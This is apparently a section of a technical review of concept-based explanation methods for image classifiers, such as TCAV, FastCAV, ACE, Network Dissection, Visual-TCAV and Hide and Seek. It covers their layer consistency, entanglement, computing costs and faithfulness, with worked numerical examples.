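A single ReLU can prevent exact consistency between *v*₁ and *v*₂. Suppose *v*₁ adds 2 to a unit's activation. If the activation is 3, the ReLU's output rises by 2, from 3 to 5. If the activation is −1, the output rises by only 1, from 0 to 1. No fixed *v*₂ matches both changes. Nicolson and colleagues proved that exact consistency is possible only if *f* is linear apart from a part that repeats at intervals of *v*₁, which they consider unlikely in a real network.

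The researchers measured the inconsistency as the distance between the two sides of the equation, using small steps. For "striped" in ResNet-50, the distance was smaller for ordinary CAVs than for CAVs from random images, so the layers share something. But the distance did not reach zero even when *v*₂ was optimised to match *v*₁.

TCAV scores can change with the layer tested. In ResNet-50, the CAVs for "striped" detected stripes with more than 96% accuracy in every layer tested. In a late layer, stripes raised the scores for "tiger" and "leopard", but TCAV scores from earlier layers suggested that these classes were not sensitive to stripes. In Elements, the concept "cross" appeared to raise the score for "solid red squares" in one layer and lower it in the next.

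To see how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues defined a consistency score:

consistency = |2 × (share of layers whose TCAV score is above the random level) − 1|

The random level is the mean TCAV score of CAVs from random images. If six of eight layers are above this level and two are below, the consistency is 0.5. Consistency averaged 0.87 over 96 pairs of classes and concepts in ResNet-50 and 0.84 over 690 pairs in Elements. If each of eight layers were equally likely to be above or below the random level, the average would be 0.27. Layers therefore agree most of the time, but 14% of the pairs in ResNet-50 and 23% in Elements had a consistency of 0.5 or less.

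The researchers left out the last convolutional layer because only linear steps follow it. The gradient there is the same for every image, so each CAV gives a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1.

### Entangled concepts

A CAV is entangled if it also points towards a concept other than the one in its label. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements and compared the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" by cosine similarity:

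| Version | Similarity of the two CAVs |
|---|---|
| Colours and shapes combine freely | No positive similarity |
| Only triangles can be red | Slightly positive |
| All triangles are red, and nothing else is | Almost as high as between two CAVs for the same concept |

In the version with free combinations, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores in several layers for the class "striped triangles". When only triangles could be red, "red" also had a high score, although the class doesn't depend on colour. Nicolson and colleagues call this score misleading, because the network made no errors on the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles and so was unlikely to be using red.

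Even if the network has perfect accuracy, red could still raise its triangle score, because everything red in this dataset is a triangle and so red would never cause an error. Testing the network on striped red squares would show whether red has this effect. Either way, a user cannot separate the effect of "red" from that of "triangle" using the TCAV score alone.

Mutually exclusive concepts can also affect each other's CAVs. The CAV for "red" pointed away from "blue" and "green", so it partly meant "not blue and not green". In ResNet-50, the CAV for "sidewalk" was most similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the hedge photographs also showed a path or road, so the similarity to "hedge" probably comes at least partly from the concept set, as with the animals in the striped photographs.

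### Position in the image

If the user flattens a layer's activations, the CAV has a separate weight for each unit at each position, so it can represent "stripes on the left" instead of "stripes". Nicolson and colleagues check for this by reshaping the CAV to the layer's grid and calculating the length of the weight vector at each position, which they call the spatial norm. For example, if a layer has two units and the weights are (3, 4) at one position and (0, 0) at another, the spatial norms are 5 and 0, and only the first position affects the concept sensitivity.

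In Elements, CAVs from images with red objects only on the left had high spatial norms on the left and norms near zero elsewhere. For ResNet-50, the researchers greyed out either the middle or the edges of striped photographs, and the spatial norms were again high where stripes remained. With ordinary photographs, each CAV's spatial pattern depended on the random set, but averaging the norms of 30 CAVs evened out the patterns.

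CAVs that encode a concept's position can be useful if the user creates them on purpose. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, the TCAV score was high for "stripes on the left", but the score for "stripes on the right" often did not differ significantly from the random level. The network's sensitivity to stripes therefore depended on where they were. A user who isn't interested in position can average each activation map before computing the CAV, which leaves one weight per unit.

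### Skin lesions: few images and a difficult contrast

Medical concepts need labels from experts, so a user often has to borrow a small labelled collection. Nicolson and colleagues did this for a ResNet50 they had trained to detect melanoma, a type of skin cancer. For the CAVs, they used derm7pt, a separate collection in which experts had labelled 12 clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks, and added labels for dark corners, dark borders and rulers, which could mislead the network. Each concept set had 70 images.

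| Concepts | Contrast images | Accuracy of the CAV classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Random | 50–65% |
| Medical | Feature labelled as absent | 60–75% |
| Corners, borders and rulers | Random | 80–90% |

When the contrast images were those without the feature, the CAVs of medical concepts with opposite meanings were often the most similar. The CAV for "regular vascular structures", for instance, had a positive similarity only with the CAV for "irregular vascular structures". Many of the TCAV scores for the medical concepts looked convincing despite this problem. They agreed across layers, and irregular features raised the melanoma score, as a doctor would expect.

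Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because the two concepts share the same contrast images. Both CAVs may then partly represent "visible blood vessels", since the images for both concepts show vessels and the contrast images don't. A relative CAV for regular against irregular structures could cancel the shared part. The researchers concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores, even though the scores matched medical expectations.

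The results for the possible distractions were also unclear. Rulers raised the melanoma score in one layer and lowered it in a later one, although the two CAVs differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. For dark borders, the spatial norms were high only at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the probe images improved the CAVs' accuracy but barely changed this pattern.

This evidence comes from one network and one collection, so it doesn't show how often medical CAVs fail. But Nicolson and colleagues reviewed published uses of CAVs in medical imaging and computer vision and found that almost no papers had checked for these problems. The few checks consisted only of computing CAVs in several layers.

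### Four checks

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training data, but acknowledge that few datasets have concept labels. Retraining a copy of the final layer shows how well a candidate dataset fits. For a hospital's network, a small set of the hospital's own images with expert labels may be more useful than a large public collection taken with other cameras.

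To test whether the source of the concept images changes the explanation, a user could compute one CAV for stripes from images of striped animals and another from images of striped fabrics, then compare their TCAV scores for the same class. Comparing two halves of a single collection cannot replace this test. The contrast images need the same test, as the skin lesion example shows.

Users can measure the overlap between concept activation vectors (CAVs) by computing the cosine similarity between CAVs for related concepts in the same layer, and between CAVs for a single concept trained with different random sets. If a CAV for "red" is as similar to a CAV for "triangle" as to another CAV for "red", TCAV scores cannot separate the two concepts. If CAVs for opposite concepts are unusually similar, their labels may not describe what they represent.

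The user should test several layers in which the CAV classifier works well on new images, and report the scores for all of them. If accurate CAVs give opposite directions for an effect, the result is inconclusive. Nicolson and colleagues treated the ruler results this way. Spatial norms can show whether a difference in position might explain the conflict.

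## How does the computing cost grow with the dataset?

The computing cost of an explanation depends on the size of the probe dataset, not the size of the network's training set. Bau and colleagues dissected one AlexNet trained on 1.2 million ImageNet images and another trained on 2.4 million photographs of places. Dissecting each network took one forward pass per image in Broden, the probe dataset. Training images add to the cost only if the user includes them in the probe dataset.

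For most methods, the cost grows linearly with the number of probe images. A few steps are quadratic, so doubling the number of images makes those steps take four times as long.

Methods are easier to compare when forward passes, backward passes, fitting (of a classifier, clusters or a dictionary), comparisons and storage are counted separately. A forward pass takes about 4 billion multiplications in ResNet-50 and about 15 billion in VGG16. A backward pass that stops at an inner layer takes roughly as much computation as a forward pass through the layers above it. The storage figures below assume four bytes per number.

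### Counting the operations in TCAV

Suppose a user tests three concepts on 500 zebra photographs, with 50 runs per concept. Each concept set and each random set has 50 images, and the three concepts share 50 random sets. The chosen VGG16 layer has 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 activations.

| Step | Count |
|---|---|
| Forward passes for concept images | 3 × 50 = 150 |
| Forward passes for random images | 50 × 50 = 2,500 |
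| Forward passes for class images | 500 |
| Backward passes for class images | 500 |
| CAVs to fit | 3 × 50 = 150 |
| Concept sensitivities | 150 × 500 = 75,000 |

Computing the 75,000 sensitivities takes only 500 backward passes because the gradient of the zebra score does not depend on the concept. In the formula *S*(*x*) = ∇*h*ₗ,ₖ(*f*ₗ(*x*)) · *v*, only *v* changes from one CAV to the next, so a program can compute each photograph's gradient once, store it, and multiply it by every CAV. Recomputing the gradient for each CAV would take 75,000 backward passes.

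The multiplications take little computation. Each sensitivity requires 100,352 of them, so all 75,000 sensitivities require about 7.5 billion, which is about half as many as one forward pass through VGG16.

A fourth concept adds 50 forward passes, 50 fits and 25,000 sensitivities, but no backward passes. A second class needs its own images and gradients, but it can reuse all the CAVs. The program can record activations and gradients at several layers during the same passes, so testing more layers adds only fits, sensitivities and storage.

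In this example, the gradients take up 0.2 GB and the activations of the concept and random images take up 1.1 GB. Each count in the table grows linearly with the number of images of one kind (concept, random or class). Fitting a single CAV is the only step whose cost can grow faster than linearly.

### How long does it take to fit a CAV?

Let *n* be the number of concept and random images together and *d* the number of activations per image. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, give these growth rates:

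| Way of computing the CAV | Growth | If *n* doubles (with *n* much smaller than *d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, exact solution | max(*n*, *d*) × min(*n*, *d*)² | 4 times the work |
| Support vector machine, stochastic gradient descent with *T* sweeps | *T* × *n* × *d* | 2 times the work |
| FastCAV | *n* × *d* | 2 times the work |

Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly after each image and passes through the images repeatedly. It was the fastest of the three support vector machine implementations timed. The original TCAV software also uses it, so most users will see computing cost grow linearly with the size of the dataset.

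Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed this by timing the fits with 10 to 300 random images. Time rose linearly for logistic regression, the support vector machine and the difference of means. It rose quadratically for concept activation regions, because the kernel compares every image with every other. With 50 concept images and 50 random ones, the kernel has 100² = 10,000 values. With 300 random images it has 350² = 122,500, about 12 times as many values for 3.5 times as many images.

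The number of runs also matters. When Wenkmann and Garreau doubled the number of runs without adding random images, the computing time rose by a factor of about 1.5. They attribute the increase to overhead, and a simple count shows where some of it comes from. If *s* runs share *R* random images and each run uses all *n*꜀ concept images, the classifiers process *s* × *n*꜀ + *R* images in each sweep. For 2,000 random images and 50 concept images, this gives:

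| Runs | Images processed per sweep |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,050 |
| 20 | 3,000 |
| 200 | 12,000 |

Increasing the number of runs from one to 20 makes the mean TCAV score much more stable and multiplies the computation by about 1.5. Increasing it from 20 to 200 multiplies the computation by a further four and improves stability less.

### FastCAV

FastCAV replaces the classifier with a difference of means. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared it with the support vector machine on eight networks, four of them convolutional, using 60 concept images and 60 random ones for each CAV. They ran both methods on ordinary processors rather than graphics cards. For the last layer before classification, the average times per CAV were:

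| Network | Activations per image | FastCAV | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 100,352 | 0.3 s | 13.8 s |
| Inception-v3 | 131,072 | 0.3 s | 17.3 s |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 196,608 | 1.4 s | 45.7 s |
| RegNetY | 1,064,448 | 6.1 s | 312.4 s |

Across the eight networks, FastCAV was on average 46.4 times faster than the support vector machine, and at most 63.6 times faster. These figures seem to be for the last layer. The gap for ResNet50 was larger when averaged over several layers, with FastCAV taking 1.1 seconds and the support vector machine 135.4. For RegNetY, the support vector machine had not finished all the layers after four days.

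FastCAV is faster than the support vector machine by a constant factor. Both methods are still linear in the number of images and activations, so a dataset ten times as large takes about ten times as long with either. The timings appear to cover only the fitting, so a whole explanation speeds up by less. With the ResNet50 times, fitting 150 CAVs one after another takes about 35 minutes with the support vector machine and 45 seconds with FastCAV. If the forward and backward passes take another 30 seconds, the total falls from about 35 minutes to 75 seconds, a 28-fold gain.

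Schmalwasser and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison with other classifiers. For ResNet50, averaged over its layers, they found:

| Classifier | Time per CAV | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| FastCAV | 0.016 s | 89% |
| Ridge classification | 0.31 s | 93% |
| Support vector machine | 2.9 s | 87% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 7.8 s | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 8.4 s | 92% |

The times are much shorter than in the main experiment, so only the ratios within each experiment are meaningful. The 46-fold gain is over the support vector machine, not over logistic regression as Wenkmann and Garreau state. FastCAV was about 500 times faster than logistic regression here. Ridge classification, a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights, looks like a good compromise for someone who mainly wants to detect the concept.

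Linear discriminant analysis shows what FastCAV leaves out. It computes the direction

*v* ∝ Σ⁻¹ × (mean of the concept images − mean of the random images)

where Σ describes how the activations vary together within each group. FastCAV gives the same direction if all activations vary equally and independently, which is a strong assumption. But Σ has *d*² entries, or about 10 billion for a layer with 100,352 activations, and 120 images are far too few to estimate them. This may be why the fuller method was both slower and less accurate.

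The faster calculation did not make the CAVs worse at detecting concepts. In ResNet50's last layer, FastCAV and the support vector machine both reached 98% accuracy. FastCAV's vectors also changed less between random sets, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.19 for the support vector machine. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the randomised algorithm that fits the support vector machine. The two methods gave similar TCAV scores for ladybirds in GoogLeNet, where "polka-dotted" and "striped" mattered more than "zigzagged".

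The researchers then used FastCAV to track concepts while a ResNet50 was training. After each pass through the training set, they computed CAVs for Broden's 47 textures in four layers, with 100 random sets, which makes 18,800 CAVs per pass. At the last-layer times above, computing these would take about an hour and a half with FastCAV and three days with the support vector machine.

### ACE: one forward pass per segment

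ACE enlarges every segment to the full input size, so each segment takes as much computation as a whole photograph. With 50 photographs and 145 segments from each, one class needs 7,250 forward passes. Explaining all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 7.25 million, more than five times the number of images in ImageNet's training set.

ICE needs much less computation at this stage because one forward pass gives it 49 patches in a 7 × 7 layer, whereas ACE needs a separate pass for each segment.

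The next step is clustering. In each iteration, K-means measures the distance from every segment to each of the 25 centres. Some other algorithms compare every segment with every other:

| Photographs | Segments | Distances per K-means iteration | Distances between all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7,250 | 181,250 | 26 million |
| 100 | 14,500 | 362,500 | 105 million |
| 1,000 | 145,000 | 3.6 million | 10.5 billion |

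The computing time of k-means grows linearly with the number of segments if the number of iterations stays the same. Larger collections may need more iterations before the groups stop changing, so programs usually limit the number of iterations. Storing all 10.5 billion distances in the last row would take 42 GB.

Ghorbani and colleagues also tried Affinity Propagation, which uses the similarities between all pairs of image segments. It typically produced 30 to 70 clusters, and a further round of clustering had to merge them. With 50 photographs, computing 26 million distances is feasible, so the quality of the clusters matters more than how fast the number of distances grows. With 1,000 photographs, that growth would probably determine the choice of clustering method.

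The computation for the final step, TCAV, barely grows with the number of photographs, because at most 25 clusters remain, with no more than 40 segments each. The program already has the segments' activations if it uses the same layer. With 20 random sets, it fits up to 500 CAVs per class, which could take longer than the 7,250 forward passes if it uses a support vector machine. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the support vector machine with FastCAV and again found stripes among the most important concepts for "lionfish", with a TCAV score of 0.78 instead of 0.73.

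### Factorisation and sparse autoencoders

Factorisation starts with one forward pass per image or crop. The cost of each iteration of NMF is then proportional to

patches × channels × concepts

Multiplying 100 images by 49 patches per image, 512 channels and 10 concepts gives about 25 million. An iteration involves several calculations of this size, but together they still take far less computation than one forward pass. The computation for k-means on patches grows in the same way. PCA can do without these iterations, but its operation count includes the square of the number of channels.

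The choice of layer can affect the amount of computation more than the number of images does. A VGG16 layer with 56 × 56 positions and 256 channels produces 32 times as many numbers per image as one with 7 × 7 positions and 512 channels. Apart from the forward passes, moving from the later layer to the earlier one therefore increases the computation as much as using 32 times as many images.

A sparse autoencoder learns from every activation vector in every epoch, which is one sweep through the data. Its training cost is proportional to

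activation vectors × epochs × channels × dictionary rows

Suppose a user trains an autoencoder with 16,384 dictionary rows on activations from the last block of ResNet-50, which has 2,048 channels. At 49 positions per image, 100,000 images give 4.9 million activation vectors. The encoder and decoder together have about 67 million weights, and training takes about three multiplications per weight for each vector. One epoch therefore takes about 10¹⁵ multiplications, roughly 2.5 times as many as the forward passes that produced the activations.

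These activations take up 40 GB. A user who can store them has to run the network on each image only once. Otherwise, the network has to process every image again in each epoch. After training, the computation needed to explain a new image doesn't depend on how many images the autoencoder was trained on.

### When the number of concepts is the problem

ConceptSHAP, the method by Yeh and colleagues for dividing credit among concepts, uses Shapley values. Exact Shapley values need the completeness of every possible subset of the concepts. With *m* concepts there are 2ᵐ subsets, so each additional concept doubles the work:

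| Concepts | Subsets |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 25 | 34 million |
| 53 | 9,000 trillion |

Yeh and colleagues kept 53 concepts for their animal photographs. An exact calculation would take about 285 years, even at a million subsets per second. A program can instead estimate the values by adding the concepts in a limited number of random orders. A thousand orders require only 53,000 evaluations, but the estimates contain some random error.

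The computation needed to evaluate each subset of concepts grows linearly with the number of images. Exact Shapley values require evaluating every subset, so removing one unnecessary concept halves the total computation, as does removing half of the images.

Shapley values can be computed without evaluating subsets of concepts when the class score is the sum of the concepts' contributions, as it is for ICE in the last convolutional layer. Each concept then changes the score by the same amount whatever order the concepts are added in, so its contribution is already its Shapley value.

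The computation needed for CRAFT's Sobol indices grows more slowly. A standard way of estimating them needs about (*m* + 1) score evaluations per random sample, where *m* is the number of concepts. With 25 concepts and 32 samples, this means 832 evaluations per image, each of which runs only the layers after the one being explained.

### Network Dissection: one sweep, many comparisons

One sweep through Broden takes 63,305 forward passes, which produce the activations for every unit in every layer that the program records. The difficulty is storing and comparing them.

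In AlexNet's conv5, each of the 256 units produces a 13 × 13 activation map. The storage for all of Broden is

63,305 images × 256 units × 169 activations × 4 bytes ≈ 11 GB

The program needs all of a unit's activations to find its 0.5% threshold, and it needs that threshold to produce the unit's masks. It can therefore either store the activation maps or make a second pass through Broden. It should not store the enlarged masks, which would take up about 100 GB at 224 × 224 pixels, even with one bit per pixel.

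The number of comparisons grows with units × concepts × pixels, so it is linear in the number of images. For conv5 there are 256 × 1,197 = 306,432 pairs of units and concepts, and comparing each pair's masks at every pixel of every image would take almost 10¹⁵ steps.

Most of these steps are unnecessary. The union follows from the sizes of the two masks:

pixels in at least one mask = pixels in the unit's mask + pixels in the concept's mask − pixels in both

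The program therefore only has to count the overlaps, which it can do by reading the labels of the 0.5% of pixels where each unit is active. The 256 units together have about 4 billion active pixels, each with only a few labels.

CLIP-Dissect needs one forward pass through the network and one through CLIP for each image, and then compares units with words across the images, without comparing pixels. For 10,000 images and 20,000 words, the table of CLIP scores has 200 million entries and takes up 0.8 GB. The same table can be reused for any number of networks.

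### Measured times for complete explanations

Operation counts leave out fixed overhead, such as the time needed to load a model. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) timed a complete method that resembles TCAV in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*. The method explains models that take in images and text, not convolutional networks. It uses CLIP scores instead of concept sets and fits a ridge regression to find a CAV for each word.

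With 328 skin images, an explanation took 60 to 90 seconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card. Increasing the number of concepts from 500 to 20,000 added only 8 seconds. The number of images mattered much more. In tests with 50, 100 and 200 images, the time grew linearly because each image needs its own forward and backward passes.

This agrees with the counts for TCAV, where adding a concept requires no new gradients. Janizek and colleagues also use the same images for every concept, so adding one requires no new forward passes. Ridge regression has a direct solution, and much of the calculation can be reused across concepts because only the target scores differ. Fitting a separate support vector machine for each of 20,000 concepts would be far slower.

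A comparison from October 2026 includes TCAV itself. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, timed several methods on photographs of faces, for the classes "attractive" and "male". Their own method hides a concept in an image and measures how the network's output changes. They separated the work that depends on the explained network from the work that a user can reuse for another one. The last column extends their RTX 4090 times to ten networks:

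| Method | First network | Each further network | Ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 348.7 s | 10.6 s | 444 s |
| TCAV | 405.8 s | 405.8 s | 4,058 s |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck model, CLIP | 1,108.1 s | 429.6 s | 4,975 s |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck model, ResNet-18 | 1,145.7 s | 481.6 s | 5,480 s |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck model, SigLIP | 1,648.5 s | 461.5 s | 5,802 s |

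For a single network, TCAV took only 16% longer than Hide and Seek. The gap was wider on an A100, a graphics card for data centres, where TCAV took 349.5 seconds and Hide and Seek took 238.0. The difference becomes large when a user explains several networks, because TCAV's activations, gradients and CAVs are specific to one network and have to be recomputed for each new one. Hide and Seek spends most of its time finding and hiding concepts in images with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, and the resulting images can be reused for any network.

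The bottleneck models learned from 162,770 images, while Hide and Seek searched 16,874 and selected 50 per concept, so the table compares typical uses rather than growth rates. Tokas and colleagues also report only TCAV's total time, not how much of it went into fitting. If fitting took most of that time, using FastCAV could reverse the order for a single network. The comparison also leaves out the time saved by reusing TCAV's gradients to test more concepts on the same network.

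### Growth rates side by side

In this table, "linear" and "quadratic" refer to the number of probe images unless it says otherwise.

| Method | Passes through the network | Growth of the remaining work | What else increases the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | One forward per image, one backward per class image | Linear with common software | Concepts × runs |
| Concept activation regions | One forward per image | Quadratic in concept examples, linear in class images | Concepts |
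| ACE | One forward per segment, one backward per class image | Linear with K-means, quadratic with all pairs | Classes, segments per photograph |
| NMF and K-means on patches | One forward per image or crop | Linear per iteration | Positions × channels × concepts |
| Sparse autoencoder | One forward per image if the activations fit in storage | Linear per epoch | Channels × dictionary rows |
| Exact Shapley values | Later layers only, for each subset | Linear | Doubles with each concept |
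| Network Dissection | One forward per image | Linear | Units × concepts × pixels |
| CLIP-Dissect | One forward per image, plus one through CLIP | Linear | Units × words |

### How to save time and memory

Caching activations and gradients usually saves the most computation, because each image then needs only one pass through the network instead of several. This also applies to random sets. Wenkmann and Garreau drew theirs from a pool of 1,000 images, so the network only has to process those 1,000, however many runs follow. However, the runs then share some images and are no longer fully independent. The stored values must be recomputed if the network's weights, the layer or the image preprocessing changes.

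With a difference of means, caching goes further. The 150 CAVs in the zebra example come from only 53 image sets, three for concepts and 50 for random images. The program can compute 53 means and get every CAV by subtraction. The sensitivities split in the same way:

gradient · (concept mean − random mean) = gradient · concept mean − gradient · random mean

For 500 class images, this takes 500 × 53 = 26,500 dot products instead of 75,000. The CAVs don't need to be scaled here, since their length does not affect the sign of a sensitivity.

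Pooling replaces each activation map with its average. In the zebra example, this reduces 100,352 activations per image to 512, which cuts storage and the computation needed for fitting by a factor of 196. The activations of the concept and random images then take up about 5 MB instead of 1.1 GB. The number of forward passes stays the same. After pooling, the CAV can no longer represent where in the image a concept appears.

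Using fewer images reduces the computation in every step. With a tenth of the images, a linear step takes a tenth of the time and a quadratic step takes a hundredth. For TCAV, reducing the class images from 500 to 100 cuts the number of backward passes by four fifths. The maximum standard error from sampling the class images then rises from 0.022 to 0.05, which is acceptable for a score of 0.9 but not for a score of 0.55.

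Mini-batches help when the data do not fit in memory. The program loads a few hundred or a few thousand activation vectors, updates its result and discards them before loading more. A difference of means needs only two running sums, however many images there are. K-means and NMF also have mini-batch versions, and sparse autoencoders are normally trained this way. Each image still needs one forward pass, and the algorithm may need more updates to reach the same quality.

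## Do the explanations report what the network uses?

A concept explanation is faithful if it reports what the network's output depends on. Showing that a layer contains information about a concept is not enough, because the later layers may not use that information.

Suppose a small network has to tell balls from bricks. One of its layers has two units: unit 1 measures roundness and unit 2 measures redness. The later layers compute the "ball" score as 3 × unit 1:

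| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | "Ball" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Blue ball | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Red brick | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Blue brick | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 2 separates red from blue without error, yet both balls get the same score. A real network may also encode a feature that it doesn't use to score one class, because it uses that feature to score another. For example, a network that recognises fire engines by their colour will probably encode the colour of balls too.

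Three kinds of test give different information about "red" in this layer:

| Test | Result for "red" | Claim it can support | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding: recognise the concept from the activations | Correct every time | The layer contains information about the concept | Accuracy of a CAV classifier, IoU, TCAR score |
| Sensitivity: take a small step along the concept's direction | Score stays the same | Small steps in this direction raise or lower the score | TCAV |
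| Removal: delete the concept and run the network again | Score stays the same | The output depends on whatever the test deleted | ACE's removal test, Hide and Seek |

According to Freiesleben, part of a network represents a concept only if it meets two conditions. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or manipulating it must change the concept's role in the prediction. Unit 2 meets only the first condition. A high completeness score doesn't show that the network uses the concepts either, because it too measures only what information they carry.

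### TCAV scores for an unused concept

In the toy network, the exact CAV for "red" is (0, 1) and the gradient of the "ball" score is (3, 0), so the concept sensitivity is 0 for every image. TCAV counts only positive sensitivities, so the TCAV score is also 0, which a user could misread as a strong negative influence.

A CAV computed from real images will differ slightly from the exact direction. If one random set gives a CAV of (0.02, 1.00), every sensitivity is 0.06 and the TCAV score is 1, while another set that gives (−0.02, 1.00) makes the score 0. Over many runs the scores average about 0.5, and the significance test correctly rejects the concept.

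The test fails to detect an error that points the same way in every run, as happened when striped animals illustrated "stripes". If the user illustrates "red" only with apples and tomatoes, the CAV points partly towards roundness, and the TCAV score is 1 with every random set. Setting unit 2 to zero and running the network again would reveal the mistake.

### A gradient describes only small steps

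Saturation can also cause TCAV to miss a concept that the network uses. Suppose a zebra score rises by 10 as the activation for stripes goes from 0 to 1, then stays level at higher activations. For a clearly striped zebra with an activation of 4, a small step doesn't change the score, so the sensitivity is 0, even though removing the stripes would lower the score by 10.

Integrated gradients, a method from research on saliency maps, addresses saturation by averaging the gradient at many points between a baseline and the actual input, then multiplying the average by the distance between them. In the zebra example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 10 over the first quarter of the path and 0 over the rest. The average is 2.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 4 gives 10, the full effect of the stripes.

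*Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes* (2024) uses integrated gradients in TCAV for this reason, but it still defines the final score as the share of images with a positive sensitivity, so the other weakness of the TCAV score remains.

### Signs without sizes

Consider two concepts with very different effects on a class:

| Sensitivities | TCAV score | Mean sensitivity |
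|---|---|---|
| 0.001 on every image | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| +5 on 60% of images, −0.1 on the rest | 0.6 | 2.96 |

The concept with almost no effect gets the highest possible score, while the one with a mean effect nearly 3,000 times larger gets a score close to neutral. Kim and colleagues noted in the original paper that the score depends only on the sign, and that one could use a measure that takes size into account. The smooth score in α-TCAV reflects how certain the sign is rather than the size of the effect, so a tiny effect still scores near 1 if the CAV is precise enough.

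Averaging the sensitivities instead would ignore that concepts differ in how far they move the activations. A sensitivity is the rate at which the score changes per unit of distance along a CAV. If striped images lie 50 units from random images along one CAV, and red images lie 0.5 units from them along another, equal sensitivities would mean very different effects on the score.

### Visual-TCAV: how much and where

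*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) combines concept vectors with integrated gradients to estimate how much a concept contributes to the network's score for a single image. It also shows where in the image the network detects the concept.

The method computes the CAV as a difference of means and averages it over all positions, which leaves one weight per unit. The sum of the image's activation maps, weighted by these values, is a concept map. De Santis and colleagues use the example images to scale the map so that 0 means no more of the concept than in a typical contrast image and 1 means as much as in a typical concept image.

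Integrated gradients then divide the class score among all units and positions, starting from a baseline in which every activation is zero. The method keeps only the positive contributions and scales them so that they add up to 1 for the class whose score rose most from the baseline. Finally, it multiplies each contribution by the unit's weight and the concept map's value at that position, and sums the products.

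Here is a made-up example with two units and two positions. The weights for "striped" are 1.0 for unit 1 and 0.2 for unit 2:

| Position | Concept map | Contribution of unit 1 | Contribution of unit 2 | Credited to "striped" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 × (0.4 + 0.02) = 0.42 |
| Right | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |

The attribution of "striped" is 0.42. To score a concept for a whole class, the method averages its attribution over many images, 200 in the published experiments. If a concept appears in only some images of the class, such as pews in photographs of churches, the average includes only those images, so a rare concept can score as highly as a common one.

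In one example, a network misclassified an ox as a dalmatian, and "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score. Another concept could also account for more than half, because the attributions of different concepts can overlap. De Santis and colleagues warn against adding attributions together, and acknowledge that the method cannot show whether a user has tested every concept that matters.

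They compared their method with TCAV in a variant of the caption experiment. They trained five small networks on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, adding a letter in a coloured square to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each network's training pictures. They then put the wrong letters on test pictures. A network must have relied on the object if it still classified these pictures correctly, and on the letter if it didn't.

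TCAV gave sensible scores for the network trained without letters. For the other four networks, it gave high scores to both objects and letters, even as accuracy on the wrongly lettered pictures fell. Both concepts may have raised the class score, so these scores aren't necessarily wrong, but they don't show which concept mattered more. Visual-TCAV's attributions followed the accuracy much more closely.

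After training on pictures that all had letters, one network classified any picture without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra, whether or not it had a "Z". Visual-TCAV correctly attributed almost none of the zebra prediction to the "Z". But it keeps only evidence in favour of a class, so it cannot show that the absence of the other letters produced the prediction.

### Hide and Seek: cover the concept and look again

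Removal tests can avoid gradients. Hide and Seek, by Tokas and colleagues, covers a concept in an image and measures how the class probability changes. It needs only the network's output, so it also works for networks whose activations the user cannot see.

To measure how much "smiling" contributes to a prediction of "male", for example, Hide and Seek uses SigLIP to turn a phrase such as "photo of a person smiling" into a vector. It retrieves the 50 images that best match this vector, divides each into patches, and covers the patches that match the phrase unusually well, about 7% of the total. It can cover a patch in seven ways, including blur, noise and solid black, and picks the one that best removes the concept according to SigLIP. If the network's probability of "male" then falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the attribution for that image is 0.3.

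The score for the whole class is the average of these differences divided by their standard deviation. Tokas and colleagues divide by the standard deviation to penalise concepts with erratic results, but this brings back a weakness of TCAV, which is that a small, consistent effect can score higher than a much larger but more variable one. For example, a concept that always lowers the probability by about 0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.0002, scores 5, while one that lowers it by 0.20 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20, scores only 1.

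To check the rankings, the researchers covered each concept with solid black in 100 images and took the average drop in class probability as the correct answer. For faces from the CelebA collection, they used existing outlines of features such as hair and glasses. For COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes, other models drew the outlines. The table gives the rank correlation with these answers for ResNet-18, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

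| Method | CelebA | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.615 | 0.315 |
| TCAV | 0.319 | 0.030 |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck model, SigLIP | 0.208 | 0.163 |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck model, ResNet-18 | 0.180 | 0.058 |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck model, CLIP | 0.149 | 0.168 |

For ConvNeXt, Hide and Seek reached correlations of 0.421 on faces and 0.257 on scenes, compared with 0.192 and 0.117 for TCAV. Hide and Seek was the best method in every comparison, but its correlations on COCO-Stuff were still low.

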